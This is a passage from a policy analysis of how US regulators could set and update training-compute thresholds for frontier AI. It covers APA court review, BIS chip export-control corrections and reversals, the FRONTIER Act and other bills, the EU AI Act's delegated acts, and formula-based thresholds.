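| Challenge | What the regulator should have in its record |
|---|---|
| Models between the two thresholds aren't dangerous | Test results for several of them, with an explanation of the link between capability and harm |
| The regulator changed its mind without good reason | An acknowledgement of the change, the new evidence, and the cost to companies that had planned around 10^26 |
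| It ignored a better alternative | A comparison with other thresholds, a cost-based exemption, and tests that don't depend on compute |
| It relied on secret evidence | The studies and methods behind the threshold, published in time for comments |
| The final threshold surprised everyone | A proposal that discussed the range of thresholds under consideration |
| It skipped a required analysis | Its estimates of costs, effects on small businesses and paperwork |

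Secret evidence (see the table) could cause the most difficulty. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit faulted the FCC for publishing only parts of the staff studies behind a rule on internet service over power lines. But a compute regulator's best evidence may be confidential test results from developers, including details of how a model helps someone make a weapon. The regulator could publish summaries and its scoring method, or commission tests on open models that outsiders can repeat. It may still have to choose between publishing dangerous details and defending its rule with weaker evidence. BIS doesn't have this problem with its chip thresholds.

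A company can still sue over a compute rule after the largest developers have accepted it. In Corner Post (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year period for suing over a rule begins when the rule first harms the company that sues. As training gets cheaper, a startup could reach 3 × 10^25 operations for the first time in 2032 and then challenge a threshold that the regulator set years before. Congress could prevent this by writing a shorter, fixed deadline into the statute.

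### A rule lost over a missing analysis

A small procedural mistake can set an agency back years. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed that companies make it as easy to cancel a subscription as to start one. By law, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives if a rule of this kind will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC estimated a smaller effect and didn't publish the analysis. An administrative law judge later found that the effect would exceed $100 million.

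The FTC finished the rule in October 2024 and included a final analysis, but never took comments on a preliminary one. On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Eighth Circuit struck down all of it. The judges thought companies had lost the chance to comment on the FTC's analysis while it could still change the result, and they did not decide whether the rule was a good idea.

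The ruling came more than 27 months after the FTC proposed the rule. If the same thing happened to a compute threshold, and algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, a number that was right when proposed would be about 12 times too high by the time of the ruling. The agency would then have to start over. If it took another 19 months to go from proposal to final rule, as the FTC did the first time, the original number would be about 70 times too high.

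A court that finds a mistake in a rule can send the rule back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes it, particularly when the mistake looks easy to fix and removing the rule would be disruptive. A regulator can ask for this but can't count on it. If the court strikes the rule down instead, the old threshold of 10^26 would normally return, and developers between the two thresholds would again have no duties.

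### Whether review is worth the delay

The main argument against court review is that fear of a lawsuit slows agencies down, or leads them to leave a bad threshold alone, even when nobody sues. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that agencies will regulate more cautiously after Loper Bright for this reason. Review may also push thresholds upwards, because a company that has to pay for safety tests can easily show a court that the rule harms it, while a member of the public who fears an untested model will often struggle to show a personal, concrete injury.

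Defenders of export controls add that judges know little about foreign policy and that the President sometimes has to act quickly. Cordell takes this seriously but doubts that it justifies exempting everything the Commerce Department does from judicial review. The government managed to carry out other laws that restricted exports for national security without the same exemption. He would leave foreign policy decisions to the President and let courts check whether officials had followed the statute. He also expects the threat of a lawsuit to make officials write clearer rules and keep better records, and thinks the cost of suing would discourage frivolous cases.

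The history of the supercomputer thresholds supports Cordell's point about the quality of evidence. The 2002 increase relied on a mistaken forecast of server sales. Under APA review, the government would at least have had to produce its evidence for that forecast, and would probably have checked it more carefully beforehand.

Judicial review can also make companies see a rule they must obey as more legitimate. This matters for a domestic regulator, which needs developers to share test results and report their training compute honestly. A company that lost in court after the regulator answered its objections has less excuse for treating the threshold as arbitrary.

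The case for judicial review is strongest when a threshold triggers expensive duties or a ban, because a mistake then has serious consequences and the regulator should be able to explain its decision. The case is weaker when a threshold only determines who must file a form with the government. Yet courts apply the same basic APA test to both, so a regulator has to prepare for a lawsuit even over a modest update.

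## Errors, corrections and reversals in rules made quickly

When BIS issues a rule without proposing it first, companies may find its mistakes only after they have started complying. BIS can correct the rule as quickly as it issued it. It can also drop the rule or announce an interpretation that companies had not expected, and it has done both with its chip rules since 2025.

### The corrections of April 2024

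On 17 October 2023 BIS released two rules, one on advanced chips and one on the equipment that makes them. Both took effect a month later. On 4 April 2024 it published a 30-page rule to correct them, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). By then the errors had been in force for 139 days. These are some of them:

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| References in eleven places to a "Note 4" that BIS had deleted while drafting | Confusion, but no change in who needed a licence |
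| A pressure of 13.33 kilopascals instead of 13.33 pascals | A figure for some chip-making equipment was a thousand times too large |
| No entry for computers containing chips from the lower performance tier | The list covered the chips but not the computers built around them |
| No mention of masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest circuits | Several controls missed a part that advanced chip factories need |
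| A new category for goods containing advanced chips, without the older controls on those goods | Some computers needed fewer licences than before |

The last mistake weakened controls on some powerful computers that had needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS moved those containing an advanced chip into their own category but applied only the newer controls, which covered fewer countries. As a result, having a better chip could exempt a computer from the licence requirement for many countries.

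None of BIS's corrections to the chip rule changed a TPP limit. Dozens of cross-references determine which goods and countries a limit applies to, and a drafter can easily get one wrong.

A comment period beforehand would probably have caught some of these errors. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, the press release for the April rule, says the clarifications answer questions from industry and others. But companies have more reason to ask about a confusing reference than to report that BIS has forgotten to control something they sell. Public comments are a better check on rules that are unclear or too strict than on rules with accidental gaps.

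The exemption from notice and comment also let BIS's corrections take effect on the day of publication. A domestic regulator could have used the good-cause exception to change kilopascals to pascals, but adding the missing masks would have been harder to defend as a minor correction because it gave exporters a new duty.

BIS also included new policy in the correction rule. For example, it began to consider applications for some less sensitive chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Companies could not comment on this beforehand either.

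BIS sometimes has to correct its own deadlines too. A rule scheduled for publication on 9 April 2026 replaced a deadline of 13 April in the foundry rule with a later one (BIS, 2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, and arms-embargoed countries could hardly buy them at all. Most countries were in the middle, and each could receive 790 million total TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027, on top of small orders and sales to specially approved companies.

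The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the rule to control model weights for the first time. Unless an exception applied, a developer needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

Nvidia objected when the government released the text, two days before publication. Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Officials answered that they had consulted industry and other governments, and they allowed 120 days for comments. Both sides may have been right, because an agency can discuss a policy with companies for months without publishing a text for everyone to check. But such consultation depends on whom the agency chooses to ask, and outsiders can't tell how it used the answers.

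Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as both the compliance date for most of the rule and the deadline for comments. On 13 May, two days before the comment period closed, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

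The rule's timing probably contributed more to its failure than the lack of a proposal. An earlier comment period might have revealed the objections of friendly countries in the middle group, such as Poland and Switzerland. But the proposal to make developers report large training runs went through a comment period and also failed under the new administration.

### The law between May 2025 and November 2026

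The May 2025 announcement did not change the text of the regulations. A copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still required certain approved data-center companies to get BIS's permission before training a model in the 10^26 category outside a list of countries. They could fine-tune such a model outside those countries if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the training operations. A reader who didn't know about the announcement would have thought these limits applied.

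The AI Diffusion Rule created a worse problem by also rearranging older controls. It moved the 2023 licence requirement for supplying the most powerful chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese and other restricted companies into a section it had rewritten as a worldwide licensing system. As Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, companies then wondered whether BIS had suspended the older requirement along with the new system.

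On Sunday, 31 May 2026, more than a year after its announcement, BIS issued guidance saying that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun to circulate in Washington two days earlier. It also summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that officials disagreed over whether the administration had accidentally opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

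This is how the rules seem to have worked between the two dates:

| Transaction | Regulations as printed | What BIS required |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips to a company in China | Licence | Licence |
| The same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence | Licence, though BIS didn't confirm this until 31 May 2026 |
| The same chips to a British company in Britain | Licence, unless an exception applied | No licence |
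| Weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations, sent abroad | Licence, unless an exception applied | No licence |

Lawyers describe the licence requirements for some other countries differently. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which exporters already needed a licence before November 2026, whoever the buyer was. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as "restoring" the requirements for the country groups concerned. The difference may only be in wording, since the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older list with a worldwide requirement, but exporters need to know which description is right when deciding whether to ship.

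The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have avoided most of this confusion. In May 2025, the Export Control Reform Act allowed it to publish a short rule, without taking comments, that restored the text from before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS instead made an announcement, which was even faster, and left the text unchanged for 18 months. When it finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it described the change as formalizing its earlier decision. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturers and the rule's worldwide reach over some chips made abroad with American technology. A company that had assumed the whole rule no longer applied would have been wrong about those parts.

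### A new reading of the 2023 rule

The May 2026 guidance had a clear basis in the text, which already referred to companies' headquarters and parents. BIS had a weaker basis for its November 2026 claim that the October 2023 rule had also restricted some remote access.

The dispute is about the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule, which required a licence for advanced chips sent abroad for an entity headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly state whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. According to WilmerHale, BIS now interprets the rule to include such rentals if the restricted company used more than 50% of a data center's compute.

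BIS's reading is reasonable in the simplest case. If a data center in Malaysia buys a thousand chips solely to serve one Chinese customer, most people would say the chips are for that customer. Saying so is much less natural when the customer uses 51% of the chips and other companies use the rest. The 50% figure is a compute threshold, and data centers could not have known they had to stay below it.

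The test also differs from the new limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP because it depends on the customer's share of a data center, so it can restrict a small arrangement and miss a much larger one. Suppose a Chinese company rents 60 H100s in a data center that has 100. It has access to only about 950,000 TPP, far below the new limit, but the supplier would have needed a licence under BIS's reading of the old rule because the company uses 60% of the total. If the company instead rents 4,000 H100s in a data center that has 10,000, it has access to about 63 million TPP, but the old rule would not have covered the arrangement because the company uses only 40% of the total.

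Most lawyers who have written about the November rule think it filled a gap. The law firm Wiley concludes that export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access. A&O Shearman writes that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad, and Jones Day describes the rule as addressing a gap. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

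These firms advise companies that might face penalties, so they have an interest in a narrow reading. But their clients would have relied on the same reading when they signed contracts in 2024 and 2025. BIS's May 2026 guidance may also have reassured data centers. In it, BIS said that genuine operators whose activities complied with the regulations did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice" (Crowell & Moring).

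Notice and comment wouldn't rule out this kind of surprise, because the APA lets any agency announce how it interprets an existing rule without taking comments. A domestic regulator might do so years after issuing the rule. But if BIS had proposed the 2023 rule first, a cloud company could have asked whether "for an entity" covered rented computing power, and BIS would have had to answer such an important question before making the rule final.

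### Reversals on the H20 and H200

The government has also reversed its position on particular chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400, below the October 2023 limits, but with fast memory, which is especially useful for running large models. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. It said it was worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and supplies it could no longer sell as planned.

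On 14 July, 96 days after the notice, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the permitted sales. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so lifting the restriction did not restore the earlier market.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. BIS put the decision into a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, effective the same day and without a request for comments. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip has to meet both of these limits:

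- TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips under the limit. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far above the limit at about 36,000. BIS seems to have chosen the number to fit chips it had already decided to allow.

The rule also requires the chip to have already been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and it limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

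Policy changed greatly even though the 4,800 TPP threshold for needing a licence stayed the same. In April 2025 the government restricted a chip with a TPP of about 2,400. Nine months later it was willing to consider allowing sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times that TPP. New technology doesn't explain the loosening, since the H200 was already on the market in April.

BIS justifies the change briefly, saying it is needed "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Behind this is a serious argument that sales to China pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Opponents answer that the chips help Chinese developers catch up. A domestic regulator making a comparable reversal would have had to publish evidence for its position and respond to opposing arguments.

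### What late comments changed

Comments can still improve a rule that is already in force. BIS answered the 43 comments on the first chip controls in its October 2023 rules, and answered some of the same questions more fully in its April 2024 rule. One company had asked whether it needed a licence to sell a part to a manufacturer in a third country if it knew the part would end up in equipment for China. BIS said its rule already required a licence for parts used to produce certain chip-making equipment. It then added a paragraph to make this explicit, but limited that paragraph to equipment produced by companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another restricted country.

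Another commenter asked about exporters who know that a Chinese factory makes chips but can't find out whether the chips are advanced. BIS answered that these exporters need a licence for certain equipment and materials. The comments therefore clarified companies' duties without necessarily reducing them.

In a December 2024 review, GAO reported that companies had found the chip rules difficult to comply with and that BIS had taken steps to help, including clarifying the rules. This supports BIS's claim that it listens after issuing a rule, but GAO did not test whether companies would have had less trouble if they had seen a proposal first.

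In 2012 GAO examined a sample of major rules that agencies across the government had issued without first proposing them. Agencies had invited comments on 77 of these rules, but for 26 of the 77 they never issued a follow-up rule or otherwise responded. Nothing forces an agency to revisit a rule it has already issued, but when agencies did respond to comments, they often improved the rule.

BIS has revisited its main chip rules fairly often, so it has done better than GAO's figures might suggest. There are two exceptions. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before comments closed, and it didn't ask for comments on the H200 rule. It isn't yet clear whether BIS will revisit the remote-access rule. Legal 500 lists several questions that the rule leaves open, including what happens to a data center that applies for a licence but doesn't receive one within 90 days. That deadline falls about four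 weeks after comments close, so BIS would have to answer quickly for its answer to help.

### The cost of undoing a rule

A domestic regulator can't withdraw a rule so easily. To repeal a rule made by notice and comment, it normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Transportation Department's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the department had not properly explained why it abandoned airbags.

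Courts also limit an agency's power to pause a rule. In 2017 the EPA suspended parts of a rule on methane leaks for 90 days while it reconsidered them. The D.C. Circuit overturned the suspension because it treated the pause as a change to the rule, which the agency had no authority to make in this way. A domestic regulator could still decide not to punish particular violations, but a general announcement that it won't enforce a rule, like the one BIS made in May 2025, would be at greater risk in court.

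This is a real disadvantage for compute thresholds, because nobody can be sure that a new one is right. Suppose that a good threshold would bring one unit of benefit a month for four years, while a bad one does five units of harm a month until the agency removes it. The agency needs six months to discover a mistake. If it can then repeal the rule immediately, a bad threshold does 30 units of harm and a good one brings 48 units of benefit. It is worth trying the threshold if the chance of a mistake is below:

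48 / (48 + 30) ≈ 62%

If repeal takes another 19 months, the average time from proposal to final rule in GAO's 2009 sample, the harm rises to 125 units and the acceptable chance of a mistake falls to about 28%. An agency that can't easily undo its mistakes should therefore be much more reluctant to try an uncertain rule, and may leave a real danger unregulated.

But this calculation assumes that the agency removes only bad rules. If good thresholds last 12 months on average because officials can drop them whenever politics changes, the acceptable chance of a mistake is 12 / (12 + 30), or about 29%, which removes almost all of the advantage of easy reversal. Companies may also put off complying with a rule they expect the government to abandon. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before BIS announced that it would not enforce it, and companies that had prepared early had wasted much of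 their effort.

Easy reversal also corrects some mistakes better than others. If BIS restricts a chip unnecessarily, it can lift the restriction and the manufacturer can resume sales, though the manufacturer may have lost money and customers. If BIS wrongly allows a sale, the buyer already has the chips by the time BIS reverses the decision. A reversal also comes too late for model weights that a developer has already published. The case for letting an agency act quickly and correct itself later is therefore stronger when it tightens a threshold than when it loosens one.

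## Ways to let a domestic regulator update a threshold faster

Congress could give a domestic AI safety regulator a shorter procedure for changing its threshold, or choose a kind of threshold that needs changing less often. This section applies each option to the same example, a cut from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 training operations, which would match about 13 months of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year. The cut would take about nine months by ordinary notice and comment if everything went well. A company with a model trained on 4 × 10^25 operations would have good reason to fight the cut, because its model would become covered.

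### Who may change the number

Legislators have mostly kept the power to lower a threshold for themselves.

| Law or bill | Who could make the cut | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Congress, because the agency may only raise the number | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Congress, by joint resolution | Not passed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Congress, after a recommendation from the Commerce Department | Expired in January 2025 |
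| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, after a yearly recommendation | First recommendation due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Threshold unchanged at 10^25 |

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post close to a domestic AI safety regulator. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The text the sponsors released defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "substantial modification" by the developer (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

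The Under Secretary could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out. The cut to 3 × 10^25 would therefore need a new act of Congress. *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow".

This fits badly with the criteria in the same section. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances normally call for a lower threshold. But even if the Under Secretary found that models trained on 4 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the required two-year review would be about whether to *increase* the threshold, and the Under Secretary would have to publish the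 answer.

This design is defensible because a company below 10^26 can plan without worrying that an official will bring it under the act, and any expansion of the regulator's reach needs a vote. But the regulator could make only the adjustments that companies would ask for, much as with the supercomputer limits.

Even an increase in the threshold would be slow. The bill requires the Under Secretary to follow the APA's rulemaking section for every regulation, and a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after final publication. The nine-month calendar allowed one month for that wait, so the longer wait brings the total to about 14 months. The APA section includes a good-cause exception that would let the Under Secretary skip public comment in an emergency, but the 180-day wait would still apply.

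The Under Secretary could try to cover more models by changing which compute counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill calls for regulations defining which changes to a model are "substantial modifications", and the compute used for those changes counts towards the threshold. This wouldn't help much, because a model trained on 4 × 10^25 operations would need another 6 × 10^25 in later modifications to reach it.

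The provision on thresholds also contains a drafting error. It refers to definitions by letter, as in "subsection (l)", but they are numbered. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, since l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is of a frontier model. The sponsors can still correct the error.

### What the 180-day deadlines would do

The US House of Representatives bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations:

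- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- licensing rules for the independent organizations that would check the largest developers
- criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

Even an established agency would struggle to do this in six months, and this agency would not yet exist. The LessWrong post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The Justice Department finished its data rule quickly, but it already had staff and had asked for comments months before its proposal.

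A missed deadline would matter more for some duties than others. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework a year after enactment, whether or not the regulations were ready. But the largest developers would not need an independent check until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organization with capacity for the work. Each month of delay in the licensing rules could therefore postpone those checks by a month.

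Congress could make the deadlines more useful by specifying what happens if the regulator misses them. For example, a default set of requirements could take effect on day 181 and last until the regulator replaced it. Without a default, someone would have to sue to force the regulator to act, and courts often respond by setting another deadline.

### Recommendations and joint resolutions

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program for advanced AI in the Energy Department. Its initial threshold is also 10^26 operations, and a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. A joint resolution requires a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, so it is no easier to pass than an ordinary law. Congress could speed this up by committing to vote within, say,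 60 days and limiting debate, as it has done for trade agreements. In the test case, the regulator would still have to persuade both chambers to impose duties on companies that were lobbying against those duties.

The 2024 bill would have given Congress even less guidance, since Commerce would have recommended changes only every two years. If progress is threefold a year, the right threshold falls ninefold between recommendations.

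California's Department of Technology must make its recommendations every year. SB 53 directs it to consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model. If the department recommended 3 × 10^25 on 1 January 2027, the legislature could pass a bill that year that would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. With a two-thirds majority, the bill could take effect immediately. This route carries little legal risk, because a legislature doesn't have to answer comments or defend its reasoning as an agency does. But it could easily fail politically, and nobody will know how well it works until the first recommendation reaches the legislature.

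### The European Commission's power

The EU gives its executive more freedom. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission consults experts from the member states, usually publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback, and then adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

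The EU's threshold is already below 3 × 10^25, so the equivalent test is a cut from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24. With three months to gather evidence and two to take feedback and revise, the process might take eight months, or eleven if the Parliament or Council asked for more time. That is about as long as an American agency needs at its fastest. The Commission's advantage is that its change takes effect unless legislators vote against it. It would have more trouble with the legal standard, because the act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and a company could argue in the EU courts that models at 4 × 10^24 operations are far from the state of the art.

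Congress couldn't copy this arrangement exactly, because the Supreme Court held in INS v. Chadha (1983) that a single chamber cannot veto an executive decision. Congress can overturn a new rule by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

The Commission has moved faster with guidance than with its formal power. In April 2025 it consulted on a figure of 10^22 operations as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and so subject to the act's basic duties. About three months later, in July, it published guidelines that raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23, after comments. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company could accept the risk and argue that the act itself sets a different line.

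The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, even if its developer used less than 10^25 operations. It considers factors such as test results, number of users and model size, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. An American regulator with this power could reach the company at 4 × 10^25 without changing the threshold for anyone else. But it would have to decide on each model separately, which would be impractical for hundreds of models.

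### Quick rules in other safety fields

Agencies that regulate aircraft and drugs can already act before taking comments, or with very little warning. The FRONTIER Act has a similar mechanism for dangerous models.

| Device | Wait before it binds | How long it lasts | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency airworthiness directive | None for operators who receive it | Until the agency changes it | Written finding, later comments, court review |
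| Temporary drug scheduling order | At least 30 days after notice | Two years, plus one more if needed | Notice to the health department and public, expiry |
| Interim final rule authorized by statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Indefinitely, unless Congress sets an end date | Later comments, court review |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | None | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Hearing, written finding, reports to Congress, review of final orders |

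### Airworthiness directives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes binding rules about particular types of aircraft by issuing airworthiness directives. To issue one, it must find that a product has an unsafe condition that probably exists, or will develop, in others of the same design. The FAA proposes many directives before issuing them. In an emergency, it relies on good cause to skip this step, sends the directive straight to operators, and later publishes it in the Federal Register, usually with a request for comments.

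A regulator can issue an emergency rule within a day. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the FAA grounded about 171 similar planes the next day. But a quick rule can be inadequate. In November 2018, nine days after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, and the United States then grounded the planes.

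An AI regulator might try the same approach after finding that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon. It could reasonably argue that the good-cause exception allows it to act within days. But planes of one type share a design, while two models with the same training compute may have quite different data and abilities, so one dangerous model would justify a rule about close copies of it more easily than a lower threshold for every developer.

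The regulator would have an even weaker case if it only wanted to keep up with ordinary algorithmic progress. In Mack Trucks v. EPA (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down an interim final rule that let a struggling engine maker sell engines above the emissions limit if it paid a penalty. The court did not accept one company's difficulties as an emergency. A regulator that had watched its threshold become outdated over a year would struggle to explain why it couldn't have started sooner.

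### Temporary orders

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has a power better suited to predictable change. New synthetic drugs can appear faster than the agency can complete the full procedure to control them, so Congress let it place a drug in the strictest category temporarily. The DEA must find this necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", considering three factors about abuse and public health instead of the usual eight. It must also publish a notice, inform the health department and wait at least 30 days. The order then lasts two years and can be extended by one year if the permanent procedure is under way.

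The notice can restrain the agency even without a formal comment period. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many people use for pain. After a public outcry, it withdrew the plan in October and asked for comments.

The order's expiry is a less reliable check. The DEA temporarily controlled a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl in February 2018. Congress extended that control several times and made it permanent in 2025.

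Congress could let an AI regulator lower its threshold by a similar order. Preparing the evidence might take three months, and with 30 days' notice the new threshold would take effect after about four months. The regulator would then have two years to complete an ordinary rulemaking. Rules in GAO's sample took an average of 19 months to go from proposal to final rule. At that pace two years would be enough, but only if the proposal were ready when the order took effect.

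If the standard were "imminent hazard", a company could argue that a gradual improvement in algorithms does not meet it. Congress could avoid this dispute by instead requiring evidence that some models between the old and new thresholds have a listed dangerous capability. Congress would also have to decide what courts may review. The drug statute bars lawsuits against temporary orders. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in Touby v. United States (1991), noting that a defendant can still challenge an order when facing criminal charges. Most AI developers would want a chance to sue before risking a penalty, and Congress could allow that without delaying the order.

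### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily order an individual developer to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after a preliminary finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would be binding as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to allow it.

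The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 more. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. Except for constitutional claims, a court could review the order only after the Secretary made it final. Each final order would need a full written finding, and each renewal a new one.

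The AI company Anthropic has drafted a bill with a different check. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a dangerous model. The judge would examine the evidence before the restriction took effect, which would delay it for as long as the judge needed.

An outdated threshold would also limit the government's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models, those above 10^26. The government could not use it against the company with a model at 4 × 10^25. However, an order also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so it could reach a small model distilled from a dangerous frontier model.

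Congress could let the Secretary issue an order against any model that meets the risk standard, whatever its training compute. Developers of models below the threshold would face a small chance of an order but no routine duties.

### Interim final rules that Congress authorizes

Congress could also tell the regulator to publish changes to the threshold as interim final rules. That would remove the first OIRA review, the prior comment period and the time for answering comments, which together take about four of the nine months. The cut to 3 × 10^25 could then take effect after four or five months, depending on whether Congress kept the 30-day wait.

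A statute that lets an agency skip the usual notice and comment has to be explicit, because the APA's requirements apply unless a later law expressly changes them. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to publish fees for foreign flights crossing American airspace "as an interim final rule", then seek comments and issue a final rule. The D.C. Circuit held in Asiana Airlines v. FAA (1998) that this was clear enough to replace the usual procedure. The court still struck down the fees, because the FAA had not based them on its costs as the statute required.

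Vaguer wording has failed in court. Health insurance laws let agencies issue "any interim final rules" they consider appropriate, and in 2017 the Trump administration relied partly on this provision to widen exemptions from a requirement to cover contraception. The Ninth Circuit held in California v. Azar (2018) that the provision did not let the agencies issue rules without first taking public comments.

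Congress could explicitly let the regulator change a compute threshold before answering comments, with the old threshold returning if the regulator had not answered them and issued a final rule within a year. This deadline would prevent the neglect of comments received after a rule is issued, a problem GAO found in 2012. It would also give companies at 4 × 10^25 a reason to delay the final rule, so Congress might let the regulator extend the deadline once.

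Unlike BIS, the regulator would still have to defend its threshold under the APA. It would have set that threshold before seeing the strongest objections, so a mistake would be more likely. But a court might be more willing to leave a short-lived interim rule in force because the agency would have to reconsider it soon.

### A number that moves by formula

Congress could avoid repeated rulemaking by writing future changes into the statute. A simple schedule would set the threshold at 10^26 for the first year, 3 × 10^25 for the second and 10^25 for the third. Developers could plan for each step, and the regulator would have no decision to defend when the number changed.

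American law already has thresholds that update automatically. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a threshold that Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and tied to the growth of the economy. The Federal Trade Commission calculates the new threshold every year and publishes it without taking comments, since it has no discretion over the result. By 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million. In its foundry rule, BIS instead used a schedule of fixed steps for the transistor limits.

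The difficulty is choosing the rate. Suppose the statute lowers the threshold threefold a year, and the true rate of algorithmic progress turns out to be different. After four years, the errors would be:

| True rate of progress per year | Error with a fixed threshold | Error with a threshold falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 times too high | 16 times too low |
| 2-fold | 16 times too high | 5 times too low |
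| 3-fold | 81 times too high | None |
| 6-fold | 1,296 times too high | 16 times too high |

The formula is more accurate than a fixed threshold when the true rate is above √3, or about 1.7, and less accurate when the rate is below that. The confidence interval of the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues lies entirely above 1.7, so even a fairly poor guess at the rate would probably beat a fixed threshold. This comparison treats a threshold five times too low as no worse than one five times too high, and a small developer would disagree with that.

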